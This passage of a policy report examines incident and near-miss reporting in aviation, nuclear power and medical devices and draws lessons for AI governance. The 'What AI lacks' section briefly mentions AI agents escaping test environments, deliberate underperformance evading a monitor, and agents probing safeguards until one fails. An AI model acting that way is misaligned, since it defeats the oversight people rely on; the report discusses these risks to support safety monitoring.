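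Events on that flight match at least three entries on the European list: the stick shaker, the misleading instruments and the abnormal flight controls. European law didn't apply to Lion Air, and even full compliance with it might not have helped, because the law allows 72 hours for the first report and the aircraft took off again less than eight hours after landing. A report filed within days can protect other aircraft, but protecting the next passengers on this one required the crew to tell the mechanics everything that night and somebody to keep the aircraft on the ground.

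In 2017, Boeing engineers discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing judged that this didn't affect safety, planned to fix it in a later software update, and did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. A working alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it might have led the mechanics in Jakarta to the sensor. Any rule that requires manufacturers to report only the defects they consider potentially unsafe allows this kind of omission.

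### Fifteen more crashes

Divers recovered the flight data recorder within days of the crash. On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings, and the next day the FAA ordered them to update their manuals with the procedure for cutting power to the stabiliser. Neither document named MCAS, though Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if the software were left as it was, a fleet of some 4,800 MAX aircraft would have about 15.4 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The House committee released this analysis a year later. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction.

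According to the committee, the analysis assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to a false activation. In a calculation of this kind, that assumption has a direct effect on the answer:

*expected crashes = false activations × share of crews who fail to recover*

If 1% of crews fail, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 false activations, which would cause 154 crashes if 10% of crews failed. The FAA had little evidence for either failure rate. Two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one had crashed. Neither crew had heard of MCAS, so it was reasonable to expect crews who had read the bulletin to do better, but nobody had shown that they would succeed 99% of the time.

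A rough calculation shows how the decision to keep flying could have seemed acceptable. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the FAA's figure would mean one crash for every 9,350 years of flying by a single aircraft. The approximately 300 MAXs in service during the 132 days between the two crashes accumulated roughly 108 such years.

| Share of crews who fail | Crashes over the fleet's lifetime | Expected crashes in the 132 days |
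| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 154 | 0.12 |
| 50% (one of the two known crews) | 770 | 0.58 |

On the FAA's assumption, the chance of another crash before Boeing fixed the software was on the order of one in a hundred. If half of all crews would fail, a crash was more likely than not within about five months. These figures are illustrative, and two crews are far too few to establish a rate. But the decision depended almost entirely on how pilots would respond, which the original assessment had misjudged.

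Even the FAA's estimate was a poor argument for waiting. Fifteen crashes over a few decades is about one every two or three years from a single defect in a single model. In the United States, whole years can pass without a fatal crash of any large airliner.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor had failed just after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew cut power to the stabiliser, as the bulletin instructed, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

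China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and EASA did so on 12 March. The FAA followed on 13 March, citing satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents. The FAA let the aircraft return in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, act only once per event and never overpower the pilot's controls. Pilots also had to train in a simulator.

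A final report would have come too late to prevent the second crash. The KNKT published its report in October 2019, just within ICAO's 12-month timeframe but seven months after Flight 302 crashed. Its preliminary report, published in November 2018, made recommendations to Lion Air but none to Boeing or the FAA. Annex 13 lets investigators recommend urgent action at any stage, but Boeing and the FAA already knew by November 2018 what MCAS had done. They had the information an incident system is supposed to supply but misjudged how soon they needed to act on it.

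Ethiopia's investigators did not publish their report until December 2022. They attributed the crash to MCAS and largely passed over the crew's actions. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but thought the report should also have examined why the crew left the engines at high power and whether the airline had prepared its pilots after the Lion Air crash. Annex 13 provides for such comments to be attached to the report, but the Ethiopian report did not include the NTSB's final comments, so the NTSB published them itself. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and Boeing is American, so outsiders could suspect either side of protecting its own country's company. Because the rules give other countries a right to comment, readers can at least compare the two accounts.

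### How much of the safety record comes from reporting

There is little direct evidence that aviation's reporting culture made it safe, although people often credit it. To evaluate its 2014 reporting regulation, the European Commission used data from 2009 to 2015 to forecast how many reports people would have filed without it. From 2015 to 2019, people filed more reports than forecast, and the reports were about 10% more complete. On accidents, the Commission wrote that the extra reporting "may have contributed" to safety, but that this was "impossible to conclude with certainty". Its public summary, European Commission (2021), omitted this uncertainty and stated that the regulation had contributed.

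The history before 2014 is also inconclusive. A 2003 directive required European countries to run mandatory reporting systems, yet the preamble to the European Union's 2014 regulation describes the rate of fatal accidents as "fairly constant" over the preceding decade. One explanation is that the directive required countries to collect reports but not to analyse them. Another is that accidents had already become so rare that further improvement was hard to see.

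That second problem affects any study. ICAO counted 25 accidents on scheduled commercial flights by larger aircraft in its European region in 2025, one of them fatal. The accident rate rose from 2.46 to 2.70 per million departures, an increase of nearly 10% that amounts to only a few accidents. A reporting law could save many lives over 20 years without noticeably changing the accident figures for any single year.

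Crashes like TWA 514 later became much rarer, but the causes are hard to separate. The crash led to NASA's reporting system, and in the same month as the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to install devices that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The devices probably contributed more than the reports, because they address the danger directly and work whether or not any pilot files a report. The reports may still have helped by identifying confusing clearances and charts.

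Much of the safety that people attribute to reporting comes from certification and training. Rules that forbid a single fault from causing a catastrophe prevent accidents before there is anything to report, and simulators let crews practise failures that most will never meet. The MAX is evidence that both matter, because both were missing for MCAS. Boeing later gave the software a second sensor and pilots a simulator session, which the normal rules would have required from the start if the original rating had been right.

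Airlines also have a commercial reason to share what they learn. A crash frightens passengers away from flying in general, and an airline gains little by keeping a hazard secret from competitors that use the same aircraft and airports. United, for example, lost nothing when TWA's pilots learned about the approach to Dulles. Manufacturers have less reason to share, because a defect in one company's aircraft can send customers to its competitor. Boeing was competing with Airbus for orders when it promised Southwest that pilots would not need simulator training, and this pressure discouraged disclosure.

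Reporting therefore explains some of the record, probably most for hazards that no single airline sees often enough to recognise. It depends on a regulator that can order a repair or ground a fleet, which is also why Bommasani and colleagues want AI incident reports to reach agencies with existing powers. The FAA had that power throughout the 132 days, but it had no rule, set before the first crash, for how much risk should take an aircraft out of service while its maker prepares a fix.

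## Nuclear power: reporting events that could have led to an accident

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The operators misread the situation and switched off the emergency pumps that were replacing the water. After about 20 minutes they found the open valve and isolated it, before the core was damaged. On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted.

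Babcock & Wilcox designed both reactors. In these reactors, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. If the steam generators stop removing heat, the water expands and its pressure rises until a relief valve opens on top of a tank called the pressurizer. At Davis-Besse, a false signal interrupted the water supply to a steam generator, and the relief valve opened as intended. It then failed to close because its control circuit lacked a relay. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes. The NRC listed the event under "valve malfunctions".

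The operators used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the reactor held. This usually works, but not when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer. The gauge reading therefore rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill up, so they turned off the pumps. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, emphasizes that training in his later account, *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

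Davis-Besse was running at less than 10% of full power, so its core produced much less heat than Three Mile Island's, which was near full power. The operators at Three Mile Island also took well over two hours to isolate the valve. A light in their control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, and they took this to mean the valve had closed. NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, adds that valves were blocking both lines of the backup water supply to the steam generators.

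Nobody died or was injured in the accident, which cost $973 million in 2012 prices. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, classifies it as a "near miss", but it would be an incident under the OECD's definition, which includes harm to property.

### Where the warning stopped

Davis-Besse reported its event on time. The NRC file dates the plant's written report to 7 October 1977, 13 days after the event; today's rules allow 60 days. The file lists the component as a valve and the cause as the missing relay. That was correct, but the missing relay was a problem at one plant, while the water level could mislead operators at any similar reactor.

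Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer who had investigated the event, proposed in November 1977 that the company tell its customers when not to switch off the emergency pumps. In February 1978 his colleague Bert Dunn warned in a memo that at full power the same event could have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. The company's customer service staff then asked another department whether the new instructions might cause a different problem. They were still waiting for a proper answer when Three Mile Island melted down, and the company had not sent the instructions.

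The NRC was no quicker to act. One of its inspectors, James Creswell, spent months trying to interest his superiors in Davis-Besse before he met two of the agency's commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident at Three Mile Island. Plants filed about 19,400 event reports between 1969 and 1979, or nearly five a day, and no NRC office was responsible for identifying which ones mattered to other plants. A letter from the NRC (1980) to a member of the public encloses a September 1979 expert review of the reports from 1976 to 1978.

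A shorter reporting deadline would not have changed any of this. Most of the people who needed to know about Davis-Besse never received the important information. After the Lion Air crash, by contrast, the aviation regulators who knew about MCAS misjudged how urgent the problem was.

### An institute that keeps its findings private

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, criticised both the industry and the NRC for failing to learn from earlier events. The NRC set up an office to analyse operating data. In December 1979 the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to which every US nuclear operator belongs.

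INPO reads event reports from all the plants, picks out those with lessons for others and tells its members how to respond. It also sends teams, which include staff from other plants, to inspect and grade each site about every two years. The grades are confidential, but the heads of the other companies learn them, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold from the public reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, partly because publication might make the industry less willing to share them.

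Secrecy encourages plants to be frank, but it prevents the public from judging whether INPO is strict enough. Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, is the best-known test. INPO criticised its management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a harsh assessment, and senior executives left. Pressure from other companies seems to have worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant.

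Like airlines, nuclear power companies feared that an accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. Most were regional monopolies in 1979, so they lost no customers by helping one another. AI developers may share the fear, but they compete for the same customers.

### By telephone within hours, in writing within 60 days

The NRC rewrote its reporting rules in 1983. The rule known as 10 CFR 50.72, which eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* reproduces online, requires the company that runs a plant to notify the NRC's operations centre, over a dedicated line, within these limits:

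| Time limit | What the company must report |
| --- | --- |
| 1 hour | It has declared an emergency, or has departed from the plant's operating limits to protect the public in one |
| 4 hours | It has begun a shutdown that the operating limits require; emergency cooling water has entered the reactor, or should have; the protection system has shut down a running reactor; it plans a news release or has told another agency about a safety matter |
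| 8 hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded; certain safety systems have started in response to a real need; a fault could have prevented a vital safety function; a contaminated person needs hospital treatment; the plant has lost major communications or monitoring |

In an emergency the company must notify state or local authorities first and the NRC immediately afterwards. Planned tests are mostly exempt from reporting. So is the failure of a single part if a backup in the same system was ready to do its job, which prevents many trivial reports.

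Most of these events must be reported even if they hurt no one. The Davis-Besse event would have required a call within four hours, because emergency cooling water entered the reactor. The company must also keep the NRC informed during an event, including about "plant behavior that is not understood". At Davis-Besse, that would have included the water level rising while the reactor lost pressure.

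The second rule, 10 CFR 50.73, requires a written *licensee event report* within 60 days of discovery. The company must write it so that someone who knows reactors, but not this plant, can follow what happened. The report has to include:

- a short abstract;
- the state of the plant beforehand, and a dated account of the event;
- the cause of each equipment failure or human error, if known;
- the safety consequences, including which other systems could have done the same job;
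- corrective action, including steps to make a repeat less likely;
- earlier similar events at the plant;
- a person to contact.

The NRC publishes these reports and names the plant. Filing a report gives a company no immunity, though the NRC can reduce a fine if the company finds and corrects its own violation. Federal rules forbid employers from punishing workers who raise safety concerns.

The NRC has since tried to cut the number of reports. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) aimed to eliminate reports of events with little or no safety significance, and extended the deadline for written reports from 30 to 60 days. Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021) describes an August 2018 petition in which the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group,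 asked the agency to stop requiring telephone notices of non-emergency events. Companies told the NRC that losing these notices would not hurt them, because they learn mainly from the written reports. Two members of the public suggested keeping the notices that have no written equivalent.

The notices are for more than learning. The NRC says it needs them for events that may require it to act immediately and for events on which it needs accurate information to answer public concern. A written report two months later would come too late for either purpose. In 2024, NRC staff proposed a compromise in *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, which would drop only the categories that are unimportant to safety, need no prompt action or can be tracked in other ways.

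In September 2026, the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules. The changes would update the reporting of nonemergency events and reduce routine reporting (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The NRC had scheduled the proposal for May and the final rule for 23 November (NRC, 2026, *Rulemaking Activities Planned*), so the final rule will probably be late too.

### A scale for telling the public

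In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to help the public judge how serious an event is, which technical reports don't do. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

| Level | Name | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |
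| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Fire at Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | Failure of emergency power at Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | A minor fault with ample protection left |

Raters assign level 0 to events with no safety significance. They consider the effect on people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and how much protection remained. An event that harmed nobody can therefore reach level 3 if almost no protection against an accident remained.

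Each country rates its own events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan put Fukushima at level 4 on 12 March 2011, at level 5 six days later and at level 7 on 12 April. The scale is a poor guide to what emergency services should do, and its creators warn against using it to compare the safety of plants or countries.

### Calculating how close an event came

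INES levels are too coarse to show which of two harmless events came closer to a meltdown. After Three Mile Island, Congressman Morris Udall asked how probable the Davis-Besse events would have seemed beforehand, and whether valves were failing as often as the NRC's 1975 risk study had assumed. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980), which advises the NRC, recounted both questions in its reply. The NRC began the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to answer such questions routinely. A *precursor* is an event or condition that raised the chance of a serious accident, whether or not it hurt anyone.

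The calculation depends on an *event tree*, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. For the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, the branches include shutting down the reactor, supplying backup water to the steam generators and injecting emergency cooling water. Some paths through the tree end in severe core damage. Analysts work as follows:

1. They screen event reports for anything that might have weakened the plant's protection.
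2. They enter the event into a computer model of that particular plant and mark whatever failed as failed.
3. They give everything that worked its usual chance of failing, even though it worked on the day.
4. The model adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage.
5. If the total is at least one in a million, the event is normally a precursor. At one in a thousand it is a "significant" precursor.

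The third step is what makes the method useful. Without it, every event that ended safely would have a probability of zero.

On 10 August 2020, a windstorm cut off the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa from the grid. The reactor shut down, and diesel generators powered its cooling for about a day until grid power returned. The NRC calculated that, given the storm's effects, the probability of core damage was 8 in 10,000. That is 800 times the cut-off for a precursor and just below the cut-off for a significant precursor.

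The real model adds up many paths, but a simplified version shows where such a number comes from:

*probability of core damage = chance that both generators fail × chance that the crew then cannot cool the core another way*

If the first chance is 1 in 250 and the second, that the crew would fail, is 1 in 5, the result is 1 in 1,250. These two inputs are illustrative, chosen to match the NRC's total. If the crew would fail half the time instead, the result is 1 in 500, and the storm becomes a significant precursor. As with the FAA's estimate for the 737 MAX, the result can depend heavily on how people would respond, and that is where data is scarcest.

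For a hidden fault that lasts for some time, analysts calculate the added risk instead:

*added probability = (yearly risk with the fault − normal yearly risk) × years the fault lasted*

A precursor programme can only analyse faults that somebody finds and reports honestly. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC put the added probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000. The hole had gone unreported because nobody had inspected the lid properly. The company later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about their inspections, and paid $28 million.

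The programme's first study, published in 1982, identified 169 precursors in the 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and used them to estimate how often US reactors would suffer severe core damage. INPO thought the estimate was far too high, mainly because it disagreed with the study about how often operators would recover from a fault. The ranking of events is probably more reliable than the exact probabilities, since many of the same assumptions apply to every event.

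There have been too few accidents to prove that any of this worked. Three Mile Island remains the only meltdown at a large US power reactor. It happened within roughly the first 430 years of combined reactor operation after 1969, and about 4,700 more reactor-years have passed without another. If the risk had never changed, the chance of the single accident falling that early would be about one in twelve, which is only weak evidence that the risk fell. Unplanned automatic shutdowns are more common, so their trend is clearer. They fell from about seven a year at a typical US reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. Shared lessons probably helped, but so did new equipment, better training and owners' desire to avoid the cost of shutdowns.

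### What AI lacks

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Researchers writing about domestic safety rules were fairly optimistic that nuclear practices, including incident reporting, could be adapted for AI. One paper recommended that developers decide in advance which events they must report. But researchers across the review repeatedly noted that AI is intangible, changes very quickly and is hard to monitor.

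Reporting should transfer fairly well to AI. The United States has fewer than 100 power reactors, most of them variations on a few designs, so a fault at one is often relevant to others. AI has far more users and uses, but copies of the same model are even more alike than reactors are. A trick that bypasses one copy's safeguards will probably work on the rest, which makes a quick warning to other operators more valuable.

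The precursor calculation is much harder to transfer to AI. Nearly every severe reactor accident passes through core damage, so analysts can measure all events against that one outcome. AI has no such common outcome, because harms as different as a wrongful fraud flag and an automated cyberattack share almost no steps. A developer could choose a single outcome, such as an agent escaping from its test environment, and draw an event tree of the safeguards meant to prevent it.

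It would then need a failure rate for each safeguard. Engineers have decades of data on pumps and valves, and a diesel generator is about as reliable this year as last. But a rate measured on one AI model can be useless for the next. OpenAI's monitor for deliberate underperformance worked well on GPT-5.6 Sol and badly on GPT-6 Astra. Reactor safeguards can fail together, as Fukushima's generators did when the tsunami flooded them. With AI, a capable agent or a person misusing one may also look for a way around the safeguards, trying each until one fails. Multiplying the separate failure rates would then badly understate the risk.

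Until developers have such data, near-miss reports for AI can at least record which safeguards failed and which one held, without estimating how likely an accident was.

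## Medical devices: adverse event reports and their gaps

US law already requires incident reports for some AI systems, because software that diagnoses or treats patients usually counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises devices for sale, receives over two million reports a year of suspected deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, according to its *MDR Data Files*. The professional society RAPS notes that manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports in the FDA's public database, so the public depends on companies for most of the evidence about their own products.

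### Who must report what

The rules date from 1984 and are in part 803 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 21 CFR 803. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out these duties:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |
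| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | The same malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital, nursing home or clinic | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, nursing home or clinic | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise work as intended, and the specifications include every claim on the label. An event is reportable if the device may have contributed to the harm, even through a user's mistake, and no proof that the device was at fault is needed. Filing a report is not an admission by the company.

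In this system, near misses are malfunctions that hurt nobody. Manufacturers must report the dangerous ones. Hospitals, where most of them happen, do not have to, and doctors' offices do not have to report anything. When the nurse in Henderson overruled the sepsis alert, for example, the hospital probably did not have to report it under part 803, even if the alert software counted as a device.

The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The agency first removes trade secrets, patients' identities and the name of the person or hospital that reported the event, but leaves in the manufacturer's name.

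### From an operating table to a recall

In February 2018, surgeons in Toledo, Ohio, were removing an abscess from Mark Levering's liver when a surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue in one movement, misfired, according to his surgeon's sworn account described in KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. Levering lost about half his blood, and staff performed CPR for 22 minutes. He came out of a coma weeks later, unable to walk or reliably recognise his wife.

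Under part 803, the hospital had ten working days to report an injury like this to Covidien, the stapler's manufacturer, and did not have to tell the FDA. Covidien then had 30 days to report it to the FDA, and also had to investigate the cause and ask the hospital for any missing details. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* lists these duties. The FDA updates MAUDE once a month, so other surgeons may wait more than ten weeks to read about an injury even if everyone meets the deadlines.

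The manufacturer's investigation works best if somebody has kept the device. In 2013 a 33-year-old woman in Illinois bled to death after what her surgeon described as a stapler malfunction. Someone threw the stapler away after the operation, and Covidien argued that her husband couldn't prove it had a specific defect. Covidien denied a defect in Levering's case too, and his family sued.

A manufacturer that finds a dangerous defect normally recalls the device voluntarily, so the FDA seldom needs to use its power to order a recall. The company must notify the FDA within ten working days of starting the recall, and the FDA then classifies the recall by how dangerous the defect is. In April 2019, Ethicon recalled surgical staplers that could leave malformed staples, and the FDA put the recall in its most serious class. A recall does not always remove a device from the market, and for software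 it usually means an update.

### Missing and late reports

Hospitals have long reported few of the device problems they see. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the FDA heard of less than 1% of device problems in hospitals, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach it. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals in 1990. When the FDA inspected 17 hospitals about 25 years later, it found that some had not reported deaths and serious injuries as the law required, and it thought these hospitals were probably typical. Nobody has a good current figure for the share of device problems that hospitals report. Manufacturers file 95% of the reports the FDA receives, but that doesn't show how much hospitals report, because hospitals are supposed to send most of their reports to the manufacturer, which then files its own.

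Manufacturers' reports often arrive late. Researchers examined about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, and MedTech Dive, a trade publication, gives their results:

| When the report reached the FDA | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Within 30 days | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 15.5% |

Among reports with usable dates, manufacturers filed 22.4% late for the highest-risk class of device and 6.9% late for the lowest, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. The study couldn't determine why companies reported late or whether the delays hurt anyone. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could probably fix much of the problem by pursuing a few companies.

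### Six million records outside the public database

Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when a surgical stapler locked. He looked for similar cases in the FDA's public database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

Manufacturers had reported thousands of malfunctions, but the FDA had let some companies report outside MAUDE. Under its Alternative Summary Reporting programme, which ran from 1997 to 2019, companies with an exemption could send a spreadsheet every few months instead of a separate report on each event. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who proposed the idea, told KFF Health News that about 15 staff were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. With spreadsheets, they could look for new problems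 and sudden increases.

This was a sensible way to save reviewers' time, and companies still had to report almost all deaths individually. The harm came from keeping the spreadsheets from the public. In 2016 MAUDE, the public database, received 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000, so a surgeon who checked MAUDE saw less than 1% of that year's reports. Robert Califf, who ran the FDA until 2017, said he had never heard of the programme. Sales representatives could show doctors the short list of public reports as evidence that a product was safe.

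The programme covered about 100 kinds of device. Breast implants accounted for nearly half a million reports over two decades, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database*. Separate exemptions let manufacturers combine injuries alleged in lawsuits into a single report. A public report on pelvic mesh that appeared to describe one injury could come with a private spreadsheet listing as many as 1,175.

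KFF Health News published its investigation in March 2019. In June the FDA ended the programme and released more than six million records, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*. The agency also reviewed the safety of staplers, and by October 2021 it had moved them into a higher-risk class with more oversight. The FDA had held the stapler reports for years, so the timing suggests that outside attention prompted it to act. This is a reason to be wary of incident laws under which only the regulator sees the reports.

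When an exemption ends, a product can seem to have suddenly become worse. Medtronic, which owns Covidien, reported 1,000 injuries and malfunctions involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended. The FDA warns against using MAUDE to calculate or compare rates, partly because it doesn't know how often people use each device.

Summary reporting continued after 2019. A public programme that began in 2018 still lets eligible manufacturers summarise malfunctions every quarter. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study that found the FDA had also continued to grant exemptions it never made public. In 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use. In 11%, it wrongly indicated that the report covered only one event, which hid nearly 12,000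 others. Summaries can save time without hiding information, but only if manufacturers complete them correctly and someone checks them.

### What recalls show about AI devices

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic assessment of how the FDA monitors AI devices after they go on sale. They examined adverse event reports in the FDA's MAUDE database for about 950 devices authorised between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the monitoring system is not good enough to assess whether such devices are safe and effective.

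Recalls are stronger evidence of a problem than reports, because a company has to conclude that something needs fixing. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them (about 6%) had a total of 182 recalls, according to MedTech Dive. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, followed by software that responded late or stopped working. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

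The early recalls suggest tests before sale could have caught some of the faults. Most of these devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. TechTarget points out that the process doesn't require prospective tests on people, which enrol patients and then track their outcomes. The health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

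Tinglong Dai, the lead author, said that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. That alone is weak evidence, because hardly any AI devices have gone through them. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. If recalls were random, nearly all recalled devices would still lack such a trial. The comparison of validated and unvalidated devices in Dai's study is more informative, though a company that skips validation may also be careless in other ways.

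A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026), found a similar link among 903 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Devices whose records lacked information on supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Devices that people had used incorrectly had an estimated 3.3 times the recall hazard, but the plausible range, 0.97 to 10.7, includes no increase. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so their findings are only partly independent.

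Adverse event reports would still be needed even with better evidence before sale. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research on high-risk therapeutic devices, which face much stricter review than most AI software. More than a third of those approved over a decade had a serious recall, and the researchers found no consistent features that would have identified those devices in advance.

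### A decline that no single doctor can see

An AI model can become less accurate when patients, scanners or hospital records change after its developer trains it, and doctors may not notice the decline as they would a jammed surgical stapler. Healthcare Brew cites a 2025 review which found that even AI programs with strong evidence before sale frequently do worse in clinical use.

Suppose that an AI tool marks suspicious areas on mammograms and its label states that it finds 90% of cancers. The hospitals that use it then replace their scanners, and on the new images it finds only 80%. If one woman in 200 has cancer, the yearly figures would be:

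| | Scans | Cancers | Tool misses at 90% | Tool misses at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One hospital with ten radiologists | 10,000 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| A hundred such hospitals | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

Across a hundred hospitals, the tool now misses 500 more cancers a year, though radiologists read the same scans and would catch some of them. But a radiologist has a 41% chance of seeing at least one miss in a normal year and a 67% chance after the decline, so she can infer almost nothing from a miss. A hospital can detect the decline more easily, because if the tool still worked as labelled, ten or more misses would happen by chance only about one year in forty. But somebody has to count the misses over a whole year, and some of the cancers will not be found until the next screening.

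Part 803 covers this decline in principle. A tool that finds 80% of cancers when its label claims 90% has failed to meet its specifications, which is a malfunction. But a single missed cancer isn't necessarily a malfunction, because a tool that finds 90% will still miss one in ten. The regulation mentions trend analysis as a way a manufacturer may learn of an urgent problem, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to do it.

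The report form is also designed for a physical object and, usually, a single event. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists fields for the lot number, the expiry date, whether the device is for single use and when the hospital returned it to the manufacturer. It lists no separate field for the software version, or for how often the tool has been wrong and on which patients. A hospital also can't return a model for inspection, and if the developer has since updated it, the version that made the mistake may no longer be running anywhere.

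The form does work when somebody can see that a result is wrong. According to openFDA, the FDA's data service, the most common problem code from May to September 2026 was for incorrect or imprecise results and readings. It had about 162,000 entries, slightly more than the code for implants that fail to fuse with bone. Many of the entries for wrong results probably concern glucose monitors, whose users can check a strange reading with a finger prick. A radiologist has no equally quick way to check a scan that the tool has marked as clear.

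Better report forms would help investigators, but finding a gradual decline in a tool's performance requires comparing its results with what later happened to patients across many hospitals. Manufacturers could do this if hospitals sent them the outcomes. Hospitals have little reason to do that work for a supplier, and privacy rules make it harder.

### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that wants to correct such a decline by retraining its model faces another obstacle, because a significant change to a device normally needs a new FDA review. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve certain changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA finalised guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

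- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests that the new version must pass and how the company will release it;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests control the risks.

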